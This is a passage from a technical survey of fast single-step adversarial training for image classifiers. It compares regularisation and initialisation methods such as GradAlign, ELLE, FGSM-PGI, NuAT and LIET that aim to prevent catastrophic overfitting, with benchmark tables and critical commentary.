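Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, and the weight λ sets how strongly non-linearity is penalized. In the two-pixel example, a penalty would discourage raising the curvature h, and if the penalty is large enough, FGSM training has to lower the loss in some other way.

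### CURE and LLR

The first such penalties were meant to replace adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that a few epochs of adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around each image. To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they fine-tuned ordinary networks on clean images with a curvature penalty called CURE:

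‖g(x + tz) − g(x)‖²

where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and t is a fixed distance. After 20 epochs, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at 8/255 had risen from 0.0% to 36.3%, though the network had never trained on an attacked image. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. Low curvature therefore seems to explain much of the robustness, but not all of it.

Qin and colleagues proposed local linearity regularisation (LLR) in 2019. It penalises the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the allowed region:

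max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

A second term penalises the predicted rise g·δ at the point with the largest error. Finding that point takes an iterative search, so LLR takes about as much compute as PGD training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* later combined a penalty on the approximation error with a rescaled attack step to prevent collapse in single-step training.

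### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion avoided the search by turning gradient alignment, their measure of local linearity, into a penalty called GradAlign:

λ · E [ 1 − cos( g(x), g(x + η) ) ]

The penalty ignores the lengths of the gradients, which makes sense because FGSM uses only their signs. In the two-pixel example with h = 1, the gradients at (0, 0) and (0.3, −0.1) are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.2). Their squared distance, which a CURE-style penalty would use, is 0.10, and one minus their cosine is 0.50. If training halved the whole loss, the squared distance would fall to 0.025, but the cosine would stay the same and FGSM would still choose the same wrong corner.

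GradAlign is slow because it needs double backpropagation. Ordinary FGSM training treats the perturbation as fixed, so it does not compute how the weights affect the input gradient. GradAlign's penalty is a function of input gradients, so training with it requires that computation. For example, with a single weight w and the loss w²x, the input gradient is w², and training needs the derivative of w² with respect to w, which is 2w. In a deep network, this means recording the backward pass that produced the input gradients and then backpropagating through it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM training.

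GradAlign does not replace the attack. Applying the penalty without training on FGSM images hardly improved robustness. A loss can be linear and still so steep that a small change to the input causes a misclassification.

### Results against multi-step training

The table shows Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds without early stopping. Robust accuracy is measured against PGD-50-10 attacks at the training radius.

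| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a penalty on gradient length | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
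| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign came within 2.5 points of PGD-10 training at 8/255 and within 4.4 points at 16/255, where FGSM-RS lost all robustness. CURE also prevented collapse at both radii when combined with FGSM training. Penalising only the gradient's length was unreliable at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across seeds.

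At a radius of 8/255, however, PGD-2 training is the better choice. It was slightly more robust than GradAlign and takes three forward-backward passes per update, while GradAlign takes the equivalent of about six because it makes FGSM training three times slower. GradAlign is worth the extra computation only at radii where PGD-2 training also becomes unstable.

The gap to multi-step training was wider on SVHN. At 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.08%, compared with 47.28% for PGD-2 and 52.08% for PGD-10. At 12/255, it reached 24.04% and PGD-10 reached 38.32%. A classifier that always predicts the most common digit would score 18.5%, so the GradAlign network had little useful robustness at that radius.

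The penalty brings no benefit where training would not collapse without it. Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by about 20 points at 16/255 but lowered it slightly at 8/255. On ImageNet, where plain FGSM training did not collapse in these experiments, adding GradAlign lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The penalty adds the same computation whether or not it prevents a collapse.

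GradAlign does not always prevent collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even at 32/255, but Zhao and colleagues' GradAlign runs at 16/255 all collapsed. Results also conflict on using the FGSM point instead of a random one in the penalty. This failed for He and colleagues, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it prevented collapse as well as the original version did. Differences in the penalty weight could explain both disagreements.

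### Choosing the weight

If λ is too small, the network still collapses. If it is too large, robust accuracy slowly declines. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255, then interpolated on a logarithmic scale. For a radius of k/255, this gives

λ = 0.2 · 10^((k − 8)/8)

so the weight grows tenfold for every 8/255 added to the radius. On SVHN it grew much more slowly, from 2.5 at 8/255 to 3.16 at 12/255. CURE's weight rose from 700 to 20,000 between 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

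A larger perturbation radius probably requires a larger penalty weight, because curving the loss surface then lowers the training loss more. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the radius, while GradAlign's penalty is at most 2λ, where λ is its weight.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider GradAlign robust to the choice of λ, since any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy at 16/255. But the weight they used at 8/255 falls just outside that range, and they selected their weights using the test sets. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, found tuning harder. They could not find a weight that made GradAlign match their own method at large radii, and de Jorge and colleagues had reported similar trouble.

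### ELLE

Their method, ELLE, checks linearity by comparing losses, so it needs no double backpropagation. For each image:

1. Draw two random points x_a and x_b in the allowed region and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Find the point between them, x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b.
3. Add λ · ( L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b) )² to the FGSM training loss.

If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is exactly the weighted average of the values at the other two points, and the penalty is zero. For a smooth loss, the gap is approximately

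½ α(1 − α) · |dᵀHd|, with d = x_a − x_b

so ELLE penalises curvature along the line between the points. In the two-pixel example, take the points (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) with α = ½. The losses at the two ends average −0.25h and the loss at the midpoint is 0, which gives a penalty of 0.0625h² before weighting. Two points that differ in only one pixel would give no penalty, because the loss is linear in each pixel separately. ELLE therefore relies on drawing many random pairs during training.

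A 30-epoch run on CIFAR-10 took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with plain FGSM and 15.89 with GradAlign. However, ELLE uses more memory because every image needs three extra forward passes.

A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to its maximum when the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then decays. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed it after noticing that FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting for 15 epochs with a linearity error ten times that of ELLE. This agrees with Sivashankar and Selvam's view that a network can stay robust without high local linearity.

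The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. Their LLR replaces the costly search with a random point.

| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR, random point | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
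| PGD-10 | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

ELLE-A is about as robust as GradAlign and trains in well under half the time. But in the same experiments at 16/255, N-FGSM reached 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack without any penalty, and adding ELLE-A to it made no difference.

ELLE is more useful where N-FGSM fails. In 200-epoch runs with a wide residual network, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 0.00% at 26/255, while ELLE kept 14.25%. At 8/255, N-FGSM did better, with 41.86% to ELLE's 39.41%. Similarly, on ImageNet, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 13.3% to 14.6% at 8/255 but lowered it from 44.5% to 42.2% at 2/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw no collapse with ELLE in any of their settings, but Pan and Yao later found it unstable in their benchmark.

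### From a penalty to plain noise

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, tried to simplify GradAlign until only the essential part was left. They first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients. This version, LogitAlign, minimises

L(x + δ₁, y) + KL( f(x + δ₁), f(x + η + δ₂) )

where f gives the network's output scores, δ₁ is the FGSM perturbation for the clean image and δ₂ the one for the noisy image. KL is the KL divergence between the two predictions. LogitAlign was slightly more robust than GradAlign and took about half the time.

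They then removed the comparison and trained on a weighted mixture of the two attacked images:

(1 − λ) · L(x + δ₁, y) + λ · L(x + η + δ₂, y)

Collapse became less of a problem as λ grew, and λ = 1 worked about as well as LogitAlign. At that setting only the noisy image remains, and the resulting method, NoiseAug, is essentially N-FGSM with noise of up to 3ε instead of 2ε.

| Training on CIFAR-10, from Niu and colleagues | Cost relative to ordinary training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
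|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 8 | 43.8% | 18.6% |
| NoiseAug | 2 | 44.5% | 21.2% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 47.3% | 25.5% |

For anyone choosing a training method, this is a serious blow to GradAlign. NoiseAug was more robust at a quarter of the cost.

NoiseAug also raised gradient alignment, although it does not optimize for it directly. In the small four-filter network, neither NoiseAug nor GradAlign produced the noise-sensitive Laplace filter that appeared in plain FGSM training. With three other common augmentations (Cutout, Mixup and CutMix), alignment did not improve and robust accuracy at 16/255 remained 0.00%, so the benefit of NoiseAug does not seem to come from extra variety in the images.

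Niu and colleagues go too far in concluding that noise is the critical component of GradAlign and the alignment penalty is redundant. CURE compares gradients at the clean image and the FGSM point without random noise, yet it prevented collapse at both radii when Andriushchenko and Flammarion added it to FGSM training. Noise and penalties are better seen as two ways to get a nearly linear loss, though noise takes much less computation.

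### A quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replace the training loss itself. Their method uses the fact that cross-entropy is a simple convex function of the output scores, however complicated the network is. Let d = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change in scores that the attack causes, p the predicted probabilities for the clean image, and y the correct label written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is never larger than ½ in any direction, so

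L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + d·(p − y) + ¼‖d‖²

Training minimises the right-hand side. The first term is the clean loss, the second is the rise in loss under a linear approximation in the scores, and the third penalises any large change in the scores. None of them contains an input gradient, so training needs no double backpropagation.

The third term matters for collapse because it discourages large score changes that make an image easier to classify, which often appear in collapsed networks. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 1 and the other class 0, and the perturbation raises the first score by t and lowers the second by t. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as t grows, so minimizing it favors networks whose own perturbations make images easier to classify. The bound equals 0.31 − 0.54t + 0.5t², which is lowest at t = 0.54 and rises after that.

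However, the formula bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found. If the attack is weak, the worst loss in the region can be far higher. This may be why the bound made FGSM-RS worse. You and Lee also attribute that failure to poor perturbations. They tested the bound on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the best checkpoint of each 100-epoch run.

| Training method | Clean, without / with bound | AutoAttack, without / with bound | Hours, without / with bound |
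|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% / 71.1% | 43.3% / 38.5% | 0.86 / 1.16 |
| ELLE-A | 82.1% / 77.6% | 43.5% / 45.5% | 0.97 / 1.21 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% / 80.8% | 45.2% / 47.0% | 0.58 / 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 82.9% / 79.8% | 45.8% / 47.3% | 3.02 / 3.27 |
| PGD-10 | 81.5% / 80.2% | 48.3% / 49.9% | 2.34 / 2.64 |

The bound added 1.5 to 2 points to every method except FGSM-RS. Because PGD-10 also gained, the gap between one-step and multi-step training barely narrowed. With the bound, N-FGSM was nearly as robust as GradAlign and trained in about a fifth of the time. GradAlign took longer than PGD-10 training in these runs and was less robust.

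You and Lee also tried to recover clean accuracy by starting with the bound and gradually shifting to the ordinary loss. For GradAlign, this kept clean accuracy at 81.8% and still raised AutoAttack accuracy to 46.7%.

Their evidence at larger radii is hard to use because the N-FGSM scores are inconsistent. N-FGSM scores 45.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in one comparison and 49.0% in another. The second comparison also lists it at 35.0% at 16/255, where other groups measured about 21%. The gains are also not universal, since the gradual version lowered ELLE-A's AutoAttack accuracy from 22.9% to 18.6% on CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network.

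### Clean accuracy and gradient masking

Keeping the loss nearly linear lowers clean accuracy somewhat compared with FGSM-RS, but little compared with PGD-10 training, which itself produces nearly linear networks. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, GradAlign's clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower than PGD-10's at 8/255 and 1.8 points lower at 16/255. ELLE's was slightly higher than PGD-10's at both radii. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' table, GradAlign averaged only 44.4% at 16/255, but the standard deviation was 15.3 points, which looks more like unstable training than a consistent effect of linearity.

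A penalty on gradients might also make gradient attacks fail without making the network robust. In principle, linearity should make these attacks more reliable, because a simple attack is then nearly as effective as a complex one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this at 4/255, where an ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20, while the adversarially fine-tuned one had 61.0% and 56.9%. But GradAlign and ELLE check linearity only at random points, which almost never lie in the direction an attacker would choose, so networks trained with them still need testing with other attacks.

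Those tests show little sign of masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used SPSA to attack a wide network trained with CURE. SPSA estimates the slope from loss values, without using the network's gradients. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack at 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The second figure is 8.3 points below the PGD-50-10 result, but multi-step training shows a similar drop, so the gap is not a reason to suspect GradAlign in particular. In Niu and colleagues' tests at 16/255, switching from PGD-50-10 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for GradAlign and 7.4 for PGD-10 training. At 8/255, it lowered both by 3.4 points.

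## Reused starting points and penalties on the model's outputs

GradAlign keeps a single attack step accurate by penalising the network's gradients, which slows training. Other methods start the attack from a perturbation that already works, or penalise changes in the network's outputs, and many do both. These include the best one-step methods in Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, where NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI each reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

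### Starting from an old perturbation

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the training attack's success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and at epoch 74 with FGSM-RS, and that the network lost its robustness at the same time. Neither happened with PGD-2, whose second step is an FGSM step that starts from an adversarial perturbation. To get a similar start without computing an extra gradient, they reused perturbations from earlier in the same training run.

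Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions. FGSM-BP starts from the previous batch's perturbations, as Wong and colleagues had tried in 2020. FGSM-EP starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch. FGSM-MEP, which gave the best results, stores a start η and a running sum of gradient signs m for each image:

1. Add η to the image and compute the gradient signs s.
2. Add α · s to η, clip the result to the allowed region, and train on it.
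3. Replace m with 0.3m + s.
4. Add α · sign(m) to η, clip it, and store it as the start for the next epoch.

The perturbation from the previous epoch serves as the first step of a two-step attack. This works only if the perturbation still fools the network after an epoch of weight updates. As support, the follow-up paper *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) notes that adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

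In the two-pixel example, suppose h rises from 0.05 to 0.15. FGSM still produces (1, 1), which raises the loss by 0.15, although (1, −1) would now raise it by 0.25. FGSM-EP starts from its previous answer, (1, 1), where the gradient is (0.05, −0.05). A full step followed by clipping moves the perturbation to (1, 0), and the next epoch's step moves it to (1, −1), where it stays. Training on that corner then pushes h back down.

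The running sum in FGSM-MEP should make no difference under the published formulas. Past signs can add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, in magnitude. Multiplying by 0.3 leaves at most 0.43, which is too little to outweigh a current sign of ±1. So sign(m) equals s unless a gradient entry is exactly zero, and FGSM-MEP is the same as FGSM-EP. Jia and colleagues nevertheless report better results for FGSM-MEP, so either their code differs from the formulas or the gap is noise.

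FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty of 10 · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖² to the loss, where f gives the network's outputs. An ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 separates the penalty's effect from that of the starting point.

| Starting point | AutoAttack, last epoch, no penalty | AutoAttack, last epoch, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random (FGSM-RS) | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 42.8% | 46.8% |
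| Running sum (FGSM-MEP) | 43.3% | 49.0% |

Either reused starting points or the output penalty was enough to prevent collapse in these runs. With reused starting points, the penalty added four to six points and lengthened training from 51 to 73 minutes. Multi-step PGD training took 265 minutes and reached 48.9%.

Jia and colleagues attribute collapse to the declining quality of the training attack. Their ablation fits this explanation, but so would results from almost any successful remedy, because the training attack fails during a collapse. Their theoretical argument adds little. It bounds the average length of the perturbations by ε/√d for an image with d values, but changing a single value by ε gives a length of ε, which is larger than the bound.

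The main drawback of FGSM-MEP is its memory use. It stores two numbers for every value in every training image, which takes about 1.2 GB on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.6 GB for FGSM-RS. Storing these numbers for full-size ImageNet would take more than a terabyte, so Jia and colleagues used FGSM-BP instead. At 8/255, FGSM-BP kept 14.3% accuracy under PGD-50, while FGSM-RS fell to zero.

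### Perturbations shared across images

Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, noticed that random crops and flips change each training image from epoch to epoch, so the perturbation FGSM-MEP stores for an image has to work on many shifted and mirrored versions of it. That makes it a small-scale universal perturbation, meaning one that fools a network on many inputs. In their test, stored perturbations were about as effective on augmented images as on the originals, while FGSM and PGD perturbations computed for the originals lost much of their effect on the augmented images.

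Several images can share a starting perturbation. FGSM-UAP keeps a single perturbation for the whole dataset. Another version keeps one per class, and a third keeps a small set and uses a two-layer network to select one for each image based on its features.

| Starting point | Perturbations stored | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | One per training image | 48.97% |
| Single | 1 | 48.67% |
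| One per class | 10 | 48.77% |
| Chosen by features | 50 | 49.18% |

Pan and colleagues report a larger gain on Tiny-ImageNet, where the feature-based version reached 18.56% and FGSM-PGI 17.56%. However, their FGSM-PGI figures are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published, apparently without weight averaging, whereas FGSM-UAP used it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, where every method uses weight averaging, FGSM-PGI is slightly ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-UAP does save memory, though, since it needs hardly more than FGSM-RS.

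These results also make it less likely that FGSM-PGI works by giving each image a tailored first step, because one perturbation shared by 50,000 images works almost as well. All the FGSM-UAP versions include the same output penalty as FGSM-PGI. That penalty had prevented collapse even with a random start, so the comparison doesn't show how much the universal perturbations contribute.

### GAT, NuAT and the nuclear norm

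Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues had made output penalties central to two earlier methods, GAT in 2020 and NuAT in 2021. Both use a training loss of the form

L(f(x), y) + λ · distance( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where f gives the predicted probabilities. The first term uses only the clean image. The second, like You and Lee's bound, penalises large changes in the outputs even if they make the image easier to classify.

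GAT measures the squared distance for each image separately, while NuAT measures the change across a whole batch:

1. Add random noise to the images.
2. Build a matrix D with one row per image and one column per class, whose entries are the changes in predicted probability from the clean to the noisy images.
3. Take one gradient-sign step that increases the cross-entropy plus λ times the nuclear norm of D, and clip the result.
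4. Recompute D for the attacked images, and update the weights to reduce the clean cross-entropy plus λ times its nuclear norm.

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of matrices that are at right angles to each other, each with rows that are all multiples of a single row. Each singular value is the size of one of these matrices.

Suppose a batch has two images and the task has four classes. If an attack shifts 0.3 of probability from class 1 to class 2 in both images, D contains one pattern and its nuclear norm is 0.60. If the shift in the second image is from class 3 to class 4, D contains two patterns and the norm is 0.85. The square root of the sum of squared entries is 0.60 in both cases. The nuclear norm thus penalises attacks more heavily when they change predictions in many different ways. Its gradient also does not shrink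 as the changes get smaller, whereas the gradient of a squared distance does.

Both methods assume that a one-step attack is reliable against a network with smooth outputs. This seems to work on CIFAR-10. In Jia and colleagues' comparison, NuAT ended with 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after 104 minutes of training. On CIFAR-100, however, its best checkpoint scored 27.5% under PGD-10, 23.0% under PGD-20, 20.2% under PGD-50 and only 11.3% under AutoAttack. This steady fall under stronger attacks suggests gradient masking. The penalty limits how much the outputs change at the point the attack finds, but they can still change a great deal elsewhere.

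### Abnormal adversarial examples

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) look for images on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. They call the resulting adversarial examples abnormal. This applies Vivek and Babu's warning sign, the ratio of the loss after the attack to the loss before it, to individual images.

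In an FGSM-RS run with 16/255 perturbations, a few abnormal examples appeared well before robust accuracy collapsed in epoch 9. Accuracy fell to nearly zero within 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The attack also began to change the output scores much more, first for abnormal examples and an epoch later for normal ones. Lin and colleagues infer that training on abnormal examples distorts the network, which then produces more abnormal examples and becomes further distorted.

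They tested this by leaving abnormal examples out of training. The collapse came later, but it still came. Abnormal examples therefore seem to speed up a collapse without being its origin. Their remedy, AAER, penalises the network for producing them:

1. Compute the loss and the output scores before and after the attack step, and find the n abnormal examples in the batch of m.
2. Let A be the average fall in loss among the abnormal examples.
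3. Let B be the average squared change in output scores for abnormal examples minus that for normal ones, or zero if this is negative.
4. Add λ₁ · (n/m) · (λ₂A + λ₃B) to the training loss.

Lin and colleagues describe the factor n/m as a penalty on the number of abnormal examples. But a count has no useful gradient, so the factor only sets the strength of the other terms. In the first term n cancels out:

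(n/m) · A = average over the batch of max(0, loss before the step − loss after it)

AAER penalizes any fall in loss that the attack causes. This takes no extra backward pass, so AAER requires much less computation than GradAlign.

AAER's penalty also takes effect later. In the two-pixel example, it is still zero when h is between 0.1 and 0.3, although FGSM already misses the worst corner. AAER may therefore be slow to respond when a network loses robustness while FGSM still raises the loss somewhat.

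FGSM-RS training at 16/255 did not collapse with AAER. This result and the experiment that left out abnormal examples are fairly good evidence that backfiring attacks help cause the collapse, but they do not explain where the first such attacks come from. The penalty helps little when training is already stable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, adding it to N-FGSM lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.8% to 47.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.9% to 22.7% on CIFAR-100.

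### Removing label information

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, presented at ICCV 2025, starts from the idea behind He and colleagues' self-fitting account, that networks infer the correct label from the perturbation. It adds that after a collapse, this label information can transfer from one image to another.

The test used a uniform grey image, which contains nothing to recognise, so an FGSM perturbation computed for it and a chosen label should consist mostly of label information. At a radius of 16/255, adding this perturbation to other images made collapsed networks predict the chosen label 44% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across seeds. At 8/255, they predicted it 10.5% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. Training had collapsed at both radii, so this kind of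 transfer cannot cause the collapse at 8/255.

The method, LIET, uses the grey image to find label information and disrupt it:

1. Compute an FGSM perturbation of the grey image for each class, and refresh these every ten batches on CIFAR-10.
2. Replace a random share of their entries with noise.
3. For each batch, choose at random whether to add or subtract the perturbation for each image's own class.
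4. Compute the gradient at the resulting point and use it for a full FGSM step.
5. Train on the attacked image with softened labels, plus a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the predictions for the clean and attacked images are.

The comparison published with LIET covers two radii on CIFAR-10, with weight averaging for the one-step methods too.

| Training method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
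|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 48.0% | 63.1% | 22.5% | 74 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.7% | 88.1% | 0.1% | 100 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.4% | 88.1% | 0.0% | 109 |
| NuAT | 50.0% | 91.8% | 0.1% | 128 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 52.7% | 25.2% | 101 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.3% | 71.1% | 25.1% | 358 |

FGSM-PGI, FGSM-UAP and NuAT do well at 8/255 but lose all their robustness at 16/255. LIET matches PGD training under AutoAttack at both radii, but at 16/255 its clean accuracy is 18 points lower.

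LIET's success at the larger radius only weakly supports the label-information account. At 16/255, the method replaces between none and all of the stored entries with noise of up to 2ε and does not clip the result. N-FGSM also uses unclipped noise of up to 2ε, and it reaches 22.5% without a step to remove label information. The output penalty could account for the rest of LIET's performance.

### Mixing old and new perturbations

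Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, are less concerned with why the attack first fails than with why training doesn't recover. Once FGSM stops working, every new training example comes from a broken attack. Their method, FGSM-PCO, keeps each image's previous adversarial example and mixes it with a new one that lies a step of 2ε further on. The old example gets a weight of p, the probability that the network gives the correct class after an ordinary attack step. The mixture simplifies to

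x_old + 2(1 − p) · ε · sign(g)

so FGSM-PCO in effect chooses a step size for each image. If the attack fails badly, p is close to 1 and the network trains on almost the same example as before. At p = ½, the step has its usual size.

FGSM-PCO was tested for recovery by switching to it after a plain FGSM run collapsed at epoch 16 on CIFAR-10 and after an FGSM-MEP run collapsed at epoch 50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Both networks regained robustness without the return to averaged weights that Pan later used. This supports the view that a collapse persists because the training examples stay bad.

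They also counted collapses over ten runs of each method with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, more runs than most papers report. FGSM-RS collapsed in all ten, GradAlign in nine, FGSM-MEP in six and FGSM-PCO in none. A reused start therefore does not reliably prevent collapse, even with an output penalty.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret because the run without mixing, the adaptive weight or the output penalty did not collapse. It ended at 48.4% accuracy under PGD-10, so there was no collapse for the method to prevent. Mixing alone ended at 10.2%. Adding the adaptive weight raised this to 50.6%, adding the output penalty raised it to 53.6%, and adding both raised it to 56.1%. FGSM-PCO was 1.2 points ahead of FGSM-MEP under PGD-10 but 0.2 points behind under AutoAttack.

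### Treating difficult images differently

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace the instability to images that the network misclassifies even before the attack. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, they extend an earlier method called TDAT. They sort training examples into five cases, based on whether the network classifies the clean image correctly and what it predicts after the attack. When an FGSM-RS run collapsed at epoch 91, the attack caused the network to classify most of the initially misclassified images correctly.

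They then trained with FGSM-RS at 8/255 while discarding examples whose loss was very high or very low.

| Examples discarded | Approximate number left | PGD-10 at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 1.2% |
| Loss above 5 | 49,800 | 1.4% |
| Loss above 4.5 | 49,500 | 43.7% |
| Loss below 0.5 | 40,000 | 4.8% |
| Loss below 1.5 | 25,000 | 50.8% |

Leaving out either the hardest 1% of examples or the easiest half was enough to prevent collapse, and leaving out the easiest half also raised robust accuracy. If these results hold across seeds, a small minority of images can determine whether a run collapses. However, the results do not show that misclassified images are the cause, because leaving out easy examples also worked.

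TDAT keeps every example but limits the spread of the losses. It starts each attack from a blend of perturbations from earlier batches, softens the labels as training goes on, and penalises output changes most for images that the network classifies with little confidence. The extended version, ETA, also gives less weight to images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 33.6% to 34.3% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 26.6% to 26.4%.

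In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of difficult images more directly. They divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, and doubled the radius for one group to 16/255. Training stayed stable when they chose a high-confidence group, but was prone to collapse when they chose a low-confidence one. In another test, halving the radius for only the four lowest-confidence images in each batch of 128 raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and PGD-10 accuracy by 0.5.

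This is causal evidence, because only the attack on the chosen images changed. It also fits the finding behind ATAS that images with large gradients collapse first, since the cross-entropy gradient tends to be large where the correct class has a low probability. But the collapses came from attacks with an enlarged radius, so this evidence doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' broader claim that low-confidence images are the primary contributors to collapse in general.

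The paper's method, DDG, is meant to give a radius of 4/255 to roughly the eight images in a batch that the network classifies least confidently, 12/255 to the eight it classifies most confidently, and 8/255 to the rest. The printed formula does the reverse when images are ranked from most to least confident, as the paper specifies. If the network misclassifies an attacked image, DDG also raises the training target for the correct class and lowers it for the most likely wrong class. A further penalty keeps the network's outputs before and after the attack step close.

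On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.3% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 55.4% for TDAT. PGD may overstate the robustness of methods that alter labels or penalize outputs, because these techniques change the scale of the model's output scores, which PGD's cross-entropy loss depends on. ETA's gain over TDAT on CIFAR-100 disappeared under AutoAttack.

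## How one-step training compares with multi-step training

At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of multi-step training's accuracy under AutoAttack and take roughly 40% as long to train. This result depends on the radius, the dataset and the network. How far it extends is hard to judge from published results, because the networks compared often differ in architecture, training length and data as well as in training method.

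### One recipe for every method

Pan and Yao designed their 2026 benchmark to remove those differences. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255, without extra data. The optimizer, learning-rate schedule, image augmentation and label smoothing are the same throughout. After every epoch, the code runs PGD-10 on one or two thousand held-out training images and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

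The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, and training time in seconds.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 6,724 | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 |
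| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 3,092 | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 |
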